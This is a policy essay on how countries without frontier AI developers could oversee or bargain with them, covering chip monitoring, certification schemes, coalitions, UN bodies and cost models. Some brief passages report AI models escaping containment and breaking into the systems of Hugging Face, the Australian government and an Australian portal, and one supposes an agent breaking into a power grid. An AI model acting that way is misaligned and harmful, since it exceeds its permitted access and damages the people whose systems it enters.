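An AI agency that divided duties as the nuclear system does would be almost useless. Its inspectors could go anywhere in Kenya and Norway, where nobody trains frontier models, while the United States and China would decide what to show them. To be useful, the agency would have to place its heaviest duties on the countries that the nuclear system restricts least.

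### Counting chips

Belfield's proposal relies on the huge amounts of computing power needed to train a frontier model. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make them. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can work out how quickly it could train a large model. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they run at 40% of full speed during training. Together they would perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who visited once a year could easily miss the whole run, so the agency would need continuous monitoring.

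Belfield describes one way to do this remotely. The monitor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and a chip that is busy training a model can't solve it in time. The monitor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. This would protect trade secrets, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the model is or how well the company has contained it. Somebody would still have to test the model and inspect the test environment to find that out.

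The plan also gives countries an incentive to take part. Under a separate agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This would put strong pressure on most of the countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, since they import their chips. The incentive would be weakest for the countries that matter most. It would put very little pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading AI chips and whose government already decides who may buy many of them. China is developing its own chips, partly because of American export controls.

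Belfield responds to three common criticisms of the nuclear comparison:

- Governments don't agree on how dangerous frontier AI is. Belfield expected tests by national institutes to supply the evidence, and in 2026 they did provide much of it, at least on hacking. The US government took that evidence seriously enough to restrict models, but it hasn't accepted international inspections.
- Software is intangible, unlike uranium. Belfield replies that training still requires enormous physical equipment. This is a good answer for models in training, but once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them.
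- The IAEA has failed. Belfield writes that most assessments judge it remarkably successful. It has certainly had failures, such as North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

The plan also assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power. If companies learn to train dangerous models with much less of it, counting chips will reveal less.

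### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

A 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues, which Belfield discusses, would create an International AI Organisation to check whether each country regulates its own developers properly, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how countries oversee their airlines. American officials would inspect OpenAI, and the organisation would review their work rather than send its own inspectors into American companies.

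This should be easier for a developer state to accept, because its own officials would handle the sensitive material. A foreign regulator would rely on the home supervisor, and an outside body would check that the supervisor had the necessary powers and staff. Such a check could have exposed the weakness of Iceland's bank supervisor before Landsbanki collapsed. But a bad mark has to have consequences for the country. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat those countries with caution. A similar listing for AI would worry Moldova much more than the United States, unless other members jointly set conditions on access to their markets.

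The Chemical Weapons Convention is in some ways a better precedent than the nuclear treaty. Its ban applies equally to every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites, and companies can protect trade secrets during a visit. Inspectors also oversaw the destruction of the declared American stockpile, completed in 2023.

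The United States accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after deciding that it no longer wanted chemical weapons, but it wants to keep building frontier AI. Even so, Congress passed a law in 1998 that allows the president to refuse, on national security grounds, an inspection requested by another member country. An AI treaty would probably contain a similar exception, and a president could apply it to almost any powerful model.

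Arms control between rivals suggests that Washington might accept inspectors if it could send its own in return. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory, and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside one in Utah. Each side agreed because it wanted to watch the other. A similar exchange on AI would have to be between the United States and China, and other countries would know only what the two chose to tell them.

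### What the United Nations already has

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all UN members, as well as companies and other organisations, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

On 21 September, the day Norway and Finland launched their appeal, the panel published a brief on loss of human control over AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports the panel's warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling". A brief like this lets a government with few specialists read one assessment instead of several hundred papers.

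But the panel can't demand anything from a developer. The General Assembly asked it to summarise and analyse existing research, and gave it no power to test models or obtain unpublished records. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, therefore had to encourage frontier developers and testing institutes to engage with the panel, as The Straits Times and WAM (2026) report. A company that declines faces no consequences. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so it can't assess some of the uses that governments worry about most.

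Kenya and Moldova have the same right to speak in the Global Dialogue as the United States. However, participating doesn't give any government access to a developer's test results, and the discussions end in a non-binding summary by the chairs. The Dialogue would be a reasonable place to negotiate the mandate of a new institution, since every government already has a seat.

A vote in the new institution wouldn't necessarily give smaller countries much power. The IAEA's 35-member board has seats reserved for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. If the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report this to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI agency used the same procedure, those two countries could block penalties against themselves.

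### The arrangements of the developer states

The United States and China were meanwhile making their own arrangements. Senior officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

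A direct channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. A third country can benefit from that too, but it isn't part of the talks. If the same agent broke into a Kenyan power grid, Kenya would have to rely on the company or the US government choosing to contact it.

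On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. External auditors could find faults that matter everywhere, but a foreign regulator would learn about them only if the auditor, the company or the US government shared the findings.

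Scientists took a different approach in an October letter, which called for containment of dangerous AI and a registry of incidents. Containment failed when OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face and the Australian government. Governments would still have to create the registry, which would be particularly useful to smaller countries if their regulators could search it and developers had to contribute.

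### The Paris Call

In Paris on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives seven, but Stanciuc names all ten.

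The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and build in ways to shut a model down, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory. A Norwegian regulator could look up whether anyone had tested a model before local companies bought it. If companies recorded gaps as well as results, the directory could serve the same purpose as a published list of Britain's tests.

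The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text has no means of enforcement. The text sets no common limit on acceptable risk, and the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. A developer also has some control over what becomes public, because someone must decide which results are sensitive.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris text and the one signed with Trump six weeks earlier. Google and Meta signed only the text with Trump. For Meta, this fits its earlier preference for dealing mainly with the American institute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussion, but his government didn't sign.

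### Smaller groups and the meetings of 2027

Norway will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. Its minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, has made frontier AI safety the priority and plans to follow up the September appeal, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the group's eight countries, all except Sweden and Lithuania, were among the appeal's first signatories. A group this small could realistically share a testing team or an incident contact point, but it would have no more legal power over OpenAI than Norway has on its own.

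Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global AI agreement, and in Paris he offered the expertise of UK AISI. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. Australia, Canada and Türkiye are also members, but Norway and Singapore would need an invitation. Members decide by consensus, so the United States could block any proposal. The Cabinet Office statement on cooperation with Norway includes a plan to look for ways the two countries' initiatives could support each other internationally, which may give Norway some influence on the G20 agenda.

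Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva in 2027. The summit would achieve more than earlier ones if the experts from the September appeal brought a working incident scheme for others to join.

The table compares what each arrangement offers a country without a frontier developer.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Seat | Information | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
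| Norwegian and Finnish appeal | 30 countries and the Commission by 22 October | Yes, if it signs | What members share; Singapore proposes a pilot | No institution yet |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | No government has one | Public reports | Approves members through the General Assembly |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members and other organisations | Yes | Open discussion | No binding decisions |
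| US–China dialogue | Two governments | No | What either government passes on | No |
| White House accord | Trump and six companies | No | What the participants disclose | No |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at first | Yes, if it signs | Public directory of non-sensitive results | No |
| Scientists' registry proposal | Not yet created | Depends on its rules | Incident records, if regulators get access | Depends on its rules |
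| Nordic-Baltic cooperation | Eight countries | Members only | What members share | Members only |
| G20 in 2027 | Large economies, the EU and the African Union | Members and invited guests | Depends on the agenda | Members, by consensus |
| Geneva summit in 2027 | Invited governments and organisations | Probably | Depends on the agenda | Can decline to sign |

None of them gives a non-developer state a right to see an unpublished test result. The Paris directory and a registry would come closest.

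### American refusal, delay and leaks

The US government has repeatedly opposed outside control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, even though the panel has no authority over countries or companies. The US government is unlikely to be more receptive to an agency that sought to inspect OpenAI.

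American companies have been more open to the idea. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for warning governments about threats. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The companies may be sincere, and they may also prefer one set of rules to dozens. They could voluntarily give an international body some of what their government won't require, but the White House could stop them, as it did when it asked them to withhold models from UK AISI.

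China has been friendlier to international institutions. It supported the UN panel, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. But the proposal focused on cooperation and wider access to AI, and didn't include foreign inspections of Chinese companies.

Slowness is also a serious objection. Four years passed between Dwight Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic agency and its founding in 1957, and comprehensive safeguards came only in the 1970s. Belfield expects an AI agency to take years or decades, while Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. To address this, Belfield proposes building the agency in stages, starting with tests by national institutes and ending with inspections of data centres. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An incident pilot among 30 countries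 is a comparable start and doesn't need a treaty.

An inspectorate could also leak secrets, because its staff might handle model weights, undisclosed software flaws or instructions for building weapons, and some of its member states would run capable spy agencies. Remote monitoring and testing on the developer's own computers would reduce the danger. Hungary has proposed that the EU have a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, and an international body could recruit in the same way. These precautions could make the risk manageable for testing, but governments would probably still withhold details of unrepaired flaws in their own networks.

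### Whether Europe's law is enough

The European Commission already has some of the powers that the new institution would need. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton urged Europe to lead in creating a global system for governing AI. Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ* (2026, roughly "EU leaders discuss control of advanced AI systems in Dublin") reports that von der Leyen replied afterwards by pointing to the AI Act. She said that critics had claimed the law would stifle innovation but that people now praised the EU for having acted first, though she admitted that the law wasn't perfect.

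She has a point that the law is more practical, since the Commission can already use it and the proposed institution doesn't exist. European governments would be foolish to neglect the AI Office while they wait for a treaty.

Finland and Estonia want the EU itself to do more. In a letter to other EU leaders before the Dublin meeting, they asked for EU measures to deal with serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* (roughly "EU needs a response plan for serious incidents"). They evidently think legal powers aren't enough without the people and equipment to use them.

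For countries outside the EU, the AI Act doesn't replace an institution of their own. Moldova, Kenya and Australia can't ask the Commission to investigate a model under the Act, and they have no right to the reports that developers send to the Commission. The EU could share more of its findings with them, but von der Leyen's signature on the September appeal doesn't oblige it to.

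## 2023 to 2026: proposals for countries to bargain together

Countries that have no legal claim on a foreign developer can still bargain with it. Since 2023 researchers have proposed that these countries bargain together, by offering or withholding things that developers and their home governments need, such as customers, chip-making equipment and electricity. The first detailed plan assumed that the leading AI countries would take part. By 2026 many researchers were asking what other countries could achieve without them.

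### A certificate for each country

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed the International AI Organisation that Belfield discusses. They call their approach "jurisdictional certification", because the organisation would certify countries instead of companies. It has five steps:

1. Countries with leading AI companies start regulating them and help other countries set up similar regulators.
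2. The new organisation agrees minimum standards with those regulators.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them, and certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also stop exporting the inputs for AI, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

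The standards could require each country to license models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations (a hundredth of California's threshold), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Developers would have to describe a model to their regulator before creating it, so the rules would cover models still in training, like the one that broke into the Australian portal.

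Enforcement would work much as it does in aviation. The UN's aviation agency publishes its audits of countries but can't ground planes, so national authorities have to act on the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight doesn't meet UN standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

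The Financial Action Task Force also audits countries, checking whether their money-laundering laws work in practice. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure, so the figures are mainly evidence that the threat of a bad listing gets governments to pass laws.

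In countries with few specialists, the organisation would offer to monitor local AI companies on the government's behalf. This would help a country with a promising developer and no inspectors, but it wouldn't help Kenya inspect OpenAI, because the organisation would act only for the country with legal power over the company. Kenya would get some assurance that American regulators were doing their job, and a say on the standards, because countries without frontier developers would have places on the board.

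### If the United States or China stays out

The aviation system works partly because the countries with the largest markets enforce the rules. An airline from a small country depends on its American routes, so its government fixes any violation that would put them at risk. If the United States refused to join the AI scheme, much smaller markets would have to enforce the rules against the largest supplier.

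The fourth step would then hurt the members badly. They would have to ban the water company's customer-service agent, and even a car whose engineers had used an American model to write its software. If China stayed out, the ban could reach much of the world's manufactured goods. Under the fifth step, Dutch and Japanese companies would have to stop selling chip-making equipment to American customers. Few governments would do any of this, and outsiders have no reason to seek a certificate if members don't enforce the requirement to have one.

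To discourage members from waiving the trade bans, Trager and colleagues would certify a country only if it had already written the bans into its own law. A government that wanted to spare an uncertified country would then have to change the law and risk its own certificate. But they also warn that if a key country left, others might follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed. A scheme that the United States never joined would lack a key country from the start.

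Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect safety or essential security. A disputed ban may have to pass a test of how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect an effective ban based on internationally agreed standards to pass. A standard that neither the United States nor China had accepted would be easier to challenge.

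Another suggestion is that a smaller group of like-minded countries could go first. The group could start sooner and its members would trust one another with more information, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept its standards.

### Conditional market access

A club can also set conditions for developers directly, without certifying any country, by letting them sell in member countries only if they meet its safety requirements. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued for this in an October 2026 commentary, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members, among others, to require testing before deployment and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and agree on red lines for developers in time for the Geneva summit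 in June 2027.

In the simplest version of the argument, a developer complies if the revenue at risk exceeds the cost of complying. The invented country puts only $150 million a year at risk, but a coalition that accounts for 25% of the developer's $50 billion revenue puts $12.5 billion at risk.

These figures overstate the threat, because a developer that leaves a market stops paying for the computing power to serve it. The developer may also doubt that the coalition would shut it out. A better rule is that the developer complies if the yearly cost of complying is below *p* × *m* × *R*, where *p* is the developer's estimate of the probability of a ban, *R* is the revenue at risk, and *m* is the share of that revenue it would lose as profit. The table assumes that *p* is 25%, *m* is 40%, and the EU accounts for a fifth of revenue, as in the earlier example.

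| Who sets the condition | Share of revenue | Revenue at risk | Profit at risk | Highest yearly cost the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented country | 0.3% | $150 million | $60 million | $15 million |
| 30 countries of that size | 9% | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $450 million |
| The EU alone | 20% | $10 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| The coalition, including the EU | 25% | $12.5 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |

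Suppose tests, audits and extra staff cost $200 million a year. The invented country couldn't get the developer to spend that, but any of the larger groups could. If the conditions also delayed releases and the total cost rose to $2 billion, the coalition would succeed only if the developer thought a ban at least 40% likely.

The coalition depends heavily on the EU. Without it, the other members would put only $2.5 billion of revenue at risk, and reaching 25% would take 84 countries of the hypothetical size. The other members could start by jointly requesting the documents that developers already write for the EU. This would also give the EU more allies if it ever had to enforce its law against a developer that refused to comply.

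### What a ban would cost the coalition

A ban also hurts the countries that impose it. Suppose customers in the coalition get twice as much value from the developer's models as they pay, leaving them $12.5 billion a year better off. If they can recover four-fifths of that benefit by switching to other models, a ban costs them $2.5 billion a year, half the developer's lost profit. If they can recover only one-fifth, it costs them $10 billion, twice the developer's loss. In that case, the developer can reasonably expect the coalition to give in first.

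A coalition therefore has its best chance when at least one leading developer accepts the conditions. Customers can then switch to that developer, and those that refuse lose sales. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Paris Call, so some developers may well accept modest conditions. If every American developer refused, perhaps because the US government had told them to, customers would have to fall back on Chinese, European or open-weight models.

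Each small member also has a reason to leave once a ban begins. If the invented country dropped out, the coalition's share would fall only from 25% to 24.7%, which would hardly affect the developer's decision. The country's own hospitals and banks, however, would regain access to the developer's models. The developer could encourage it to leave by offering a discount or a new data centre. Writing the ban into national law, as Trager and colleagues suggest, would make it harder for members to leave quietly. The coalition could also agree to compensate the members that a ban hurts most.

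### Retaliation from Washington

US retaliation could harm a country that joins a bargaining coalition much more than losing one developer would. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects that the US would probably react even to a careful joint effort to build AI capacity. It lists possible measures: licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and tariffs on semiconductors and the equipment that makes them. An open threat to shut out American companies would presumably provoke a stronger response.

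If the invented country sells $5 billion of goods a year to the United States, a 10% tariff would cost its exporters and their American customers up to $500 million a year between them, more than three times what the developer earns in the country. A large coalition could respond with tariffs of its own, but a government that depends on American troops or intelligence might not want to take part.

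Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks this danger already limits the EU. He argues that as soon as a rule becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US administration for help. The administration can also act without being asked. In September it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, which gave companies that might have been willing to share them a reason not to. A coalition would need to offer or threaten enough to outweigh a developer's fear of its own government.

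### Inputs for chips

Europe, Japan and South Korea make products that American developers can't easily replace, including the lithography machines that print chips, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Forethought, a research organisation, describes a possible "chips for frontier access" deal, in which these countries would keep supplying the United States and receive its best models in return.

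The deal depends on the United States being unable to make the inputs itself or get them elsewhere soon. It also depends on the supplier countries controlling them, but American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. If a supplier country stopped exports, its own companies would lose their best customers, and it would probably lose access to American processors. Japan's Noetra project, for example, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

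The supplier countries might also worry that the United States would break the deal once it no longer needed them. Forethought passes on an idea from the AI Futures Project, another research group, to give allies kill switches at a much later stage, which they could use to destroy American data centres if the United States cut off their access. No US government is likely to accept this, and an accident or a theft could cause enormous damage.

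Brookings opposes any use of supply positions as pressure, because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers that both sides show restraint because each depends on the other. Only a few countries could apply such pressure, chiefly the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as Taiwan.

### Sites, energy and import contracts

Countries with spare electricity can host data centres. In an essay on importing AI, Leicht recommends "compute for access", in which a government helps a developer build computing capacity in return for guaranteed use of the developer's models in public services and local companies. He mentions the Gulf states and Norway as sources of computing power. He writes that a technology agreement between Britain and the United States moved towards a similar arrangement but has stalled.

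The host provides land, grid connections and electricity that its own industry might have used. Its bargaining power is greatest before construction, while the developer can still choose another country, but if it asks for too much then, it may lose the project. After construction, the building is on the host's territory and its inspectors can visit, though the developer's home government may still be able to stop the service.

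A country without a site to offer can bargain over the terms on which it buys AI. Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers. A supplier may raise prices, and a buyer can limit this by making it easy to switch models. A supplier may also ration computing power when it is scarce, so he advises buying from several providers and keeping some capacity at home. The third risk is that a supplier cuts a country off entirely. Leicht thinks that no country can fully insure against this at a bearable cost, but that a secure national data centre and a weaker model from a close ally would reduce the harm.

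Leicht wrote these terms to secure supply, and a government would have to add its own terms on oversight. It could ask for notice of incidents within 24 hours, copies of safety reports, or a visit from the developer's engineers after a serious failure. Several governments buying together could ask for more. But a country that uses its bargaining power to get guaranteed access has less left to negotiate for inspections.

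American officials are also offering other countries deals on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an export programme that Michael Kratsios presented in New Delhi, with loans for buyers, help for their public services, and a scheme to connect their leading AI companies to American technology. A separate partnership with India focuses partly on "pro-innovation regulation". Such deals can help a country adopt AI, but they may discourage it from setting strict rules.

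Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, may restrict which other initiatives its members can join. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that describes joining as a commitment that can't be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The wording could cover a middle-power coalition as well as Chinese projects. The draft is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it.

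### Neutral verification

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous models, each would want to check that the other was complying. Neither would readily trust inspectors from the rival's government, so a third country could provide the laboratory and staff. Trager and colleagues cite a comparison by Hans Blix, a former head of the UN's nuclear agency, who said that people trust a lift less if the building's owner has inspected it.

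This role needs specialists, secure premises and a reputation for fairness, but not a large market, so Singapore, Switzerland or Norway could plausibly prepare for it. Preparing would cost little compared with a data centre, but would be useful only if both powers want verification. A host would also have to convince both that it could keep the developers' secrets.

The host would see much more than other countries, at least about the models the agreement covers. But Washington and Beijing might let the host report only whether each side had kept its promises. Kenya would then learn of a violation without the details its own regulator needed.

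### Building a frontier model together

The most expensive way to gain leverage is to stop depending on foreign developers. ECFR wants the EU to start a club that would share the cost of frontier models and look for cheaper methods, for example in robotics. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries share pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model. It also identifies an opportunity in reliable AI for industries that need control over their tools. Its precedents are the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

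*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that a frontier model project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, and expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, two years of negotiation between the partners would raise the cost to $900 billion. Leicht treats the project as a last resort in case the United States restricts access and other kinds of leverage fail. In his essay on imports, he calls it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers will build their own frontier models.

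Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on equipment for AI. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for its planned AI "gigafactories" and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings estimates that even a narrower joint programme for robots and industry would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions.

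The invented country accounts for 0.3 of the coalition's 25 percentage points, or 1.2%. Paying that share of the project would cost it $6 billion, or $1.5 billion a year, which is ten times what its customers now pay the American developer. The EU, Japan and other rich countries would have to pay most of the bill, and they would expect to control the result.

A joint model would give the countries that owned it legal power over one frontier developer. Their regulators could learn how such a company works and test the model at every stage. The regulators would still need access to American and Chinese models as long as their citizens used them. The project would also add another competitor to the AI race, and Leicht notes that some safety advocates have hesitated to support European models for that reason.

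Some forms of cooperation are less demanding. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan recommend that middle powers start with problems that already have good data and technology available. Such a project could produce useful tools for hospitals or farmers but would give its members little influence over frontier developers.

### The argument over strategy

Leicht thinks the whole effort to influence American and Chinese developers from outside is failing. He argues that rules such as the EU's worked best when few politicians noticed them, and that the US government now closely watches anyone who regulates its companies. He also thinks the effort does harm, because critics in the United States accuse safety advocates of importing European rules, while governments elsewhere see a movement that would use their limited bargaining power for other people's safety.

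He wants advocates to help middle powers protect themselves instead. That means stronger defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, plans for an economy in which revenue moves from local workers to American companies, and better advice for governments that haven't yet thought seriously about advanced AI. These measures are useful even to a country with no leverage.

Enforcement of the EU's law since August 2026 suggests that Leicht is too pessimistic about small requests. American and Chinese companies have answered the European Commission's questions, although their home governments could have objected. But his prediction is about burdensome demands, and the Commission hasn't yet made one in public. He also doubts that the EU's rules added enough to California's to justify the effort, but California's rules don't give a European regulator the right to demand a model's weights.

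Yoshua Bengio and others argue for a coalition. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) reports that some speakers at a June discussion thought Canada could lead it. An unnamed policy advocate there described people who want regulation in the United States too, but look to middle powers because they doubt that the US government is "a reliable, good-faith actor". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House.

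The two sides disagree more about what the United States would tolerate than about the risks. Leicht can't imagine an American government letting other countries dictate how its companies develop AI. Supporters of a coalition can reply that in October the White House dropped its objection to British testing after lobbying by a single ally. But Britain was asking to keep something it already had, and offered valuable expertise in return.

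In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that the best strategy depends on how fast the leading models improve and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap produce "Chokepoint World", where the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access. The other combinations are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

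The gap also determines how well conditional market access would work. A threat to ban a model is believable when the gap is small, because customers can recover most of their losses by switching to another. A larger gap makes a ban more harmful to the coalition, so the coalition is less likely to get its conditions met when foreign models are most capable. Countries that want to set conditions would do better to agree on them early.

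Winter-Levy and his colleagues think a position at a bottleneck in the supply chain would be valuable in almost any future, especially the most dangerous ones. They also advise governments to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear. This is sound advice for South Korea, which already has such a position, but a country with no realistic prospect of one would waste money trying to create it.

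Brookings focuses more on what middle powers can build. It calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management", and wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool the expensive parts of AI while each keeps control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, water systems and other areas where buyers care who operates the technology. Governments would create demand by agreeing to buy one another's products.

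This plan would give a regulator local suppliers to inspect in fields where a failure could do serious harm. But many of those suppliers would still build on American or Chinese models, which Brookings expects to remain important. The regulator might therefore be able to examine how the water company's agent worked, but not the model inside it.

### Countries with neither a large market nor scarce inputs

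Most members of the African Union (AU) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have little they could use to threaten a developer. Exceptions include Malaysia, which tests and packages roughly 13% of the world's chips, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt. These industries give the two governments something to trade, but no obvious leverage over a particular AI company.

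Both groups have so far concentrated on advice and skills. The AU adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that encourages its 55 members to write national policies, train people and invest in data and computing. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund with money from public, private and charitable sources. Even fully funded, it would equal only 12% of Leicht's cost estimate for a frontier model, so the money would be better spent on skills, local data and ordinary computing capacity.

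ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 and a voluntary extension covering generative AI the next year. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* presents ASEAN's AI Safety Network as a way for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia to shape AI safety by pooling resources and using their markets. Singapore already leads joint tests in the international network of institutes, so it could pass on methods and train staff from its neighbours. But ASEAN usually decides by consensus, so a single member with a valuable American or Chinese investment could block a joint threat.

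A regional group can still make requests that cost the developer little. Suppose all AU members together provided 2% of the developer's revenue, or $1 billion a year. On the same assumptions as before, $400 million of profit would be at risk, and the developer would accept costs of up to $100 million. That could pay for safety tests in Kiswahili, Hausa and Amharic, a contact available at any hour, and prompt warnings of incidents. It probably wouldn't persuade the developer to delay a release.

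The larger powers may divide these groups before they can bargain. Bremmer (2026), who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, warns that the United States and China will lock developing countries into bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, and the Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability* describes it as an explicit appeal to the Global South. Kazakhstan joined both this organisation and Pax Silica, but the draft State Department letter suggests that Washington may not let countries belong to both for long.

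A government can protect itself somewhat by keeping contracts short and refusing clauses that forbid sharing incident reports with its neighbours. It can also join a larger coalition and adopt its conditions without helping to enforce them at first. The coalition would gain a little market share and a broader claim to speak for the world, and the new member could ask for copies of the developers' reports in return.

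Local expertise makes all of these arrangements more useful. In an online reply to Leicht, Oladimeji writes that Nigerian officials who understand how AI systems fail can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. The AU's treaty for a common medicines agency, in force since 2021, is a precedent for sharing such expertise. The agency is meant to support national regulators with few staff. A similar team for AI could start with a dozen people who read developers' safety reports and tell member governments which findings affect them.
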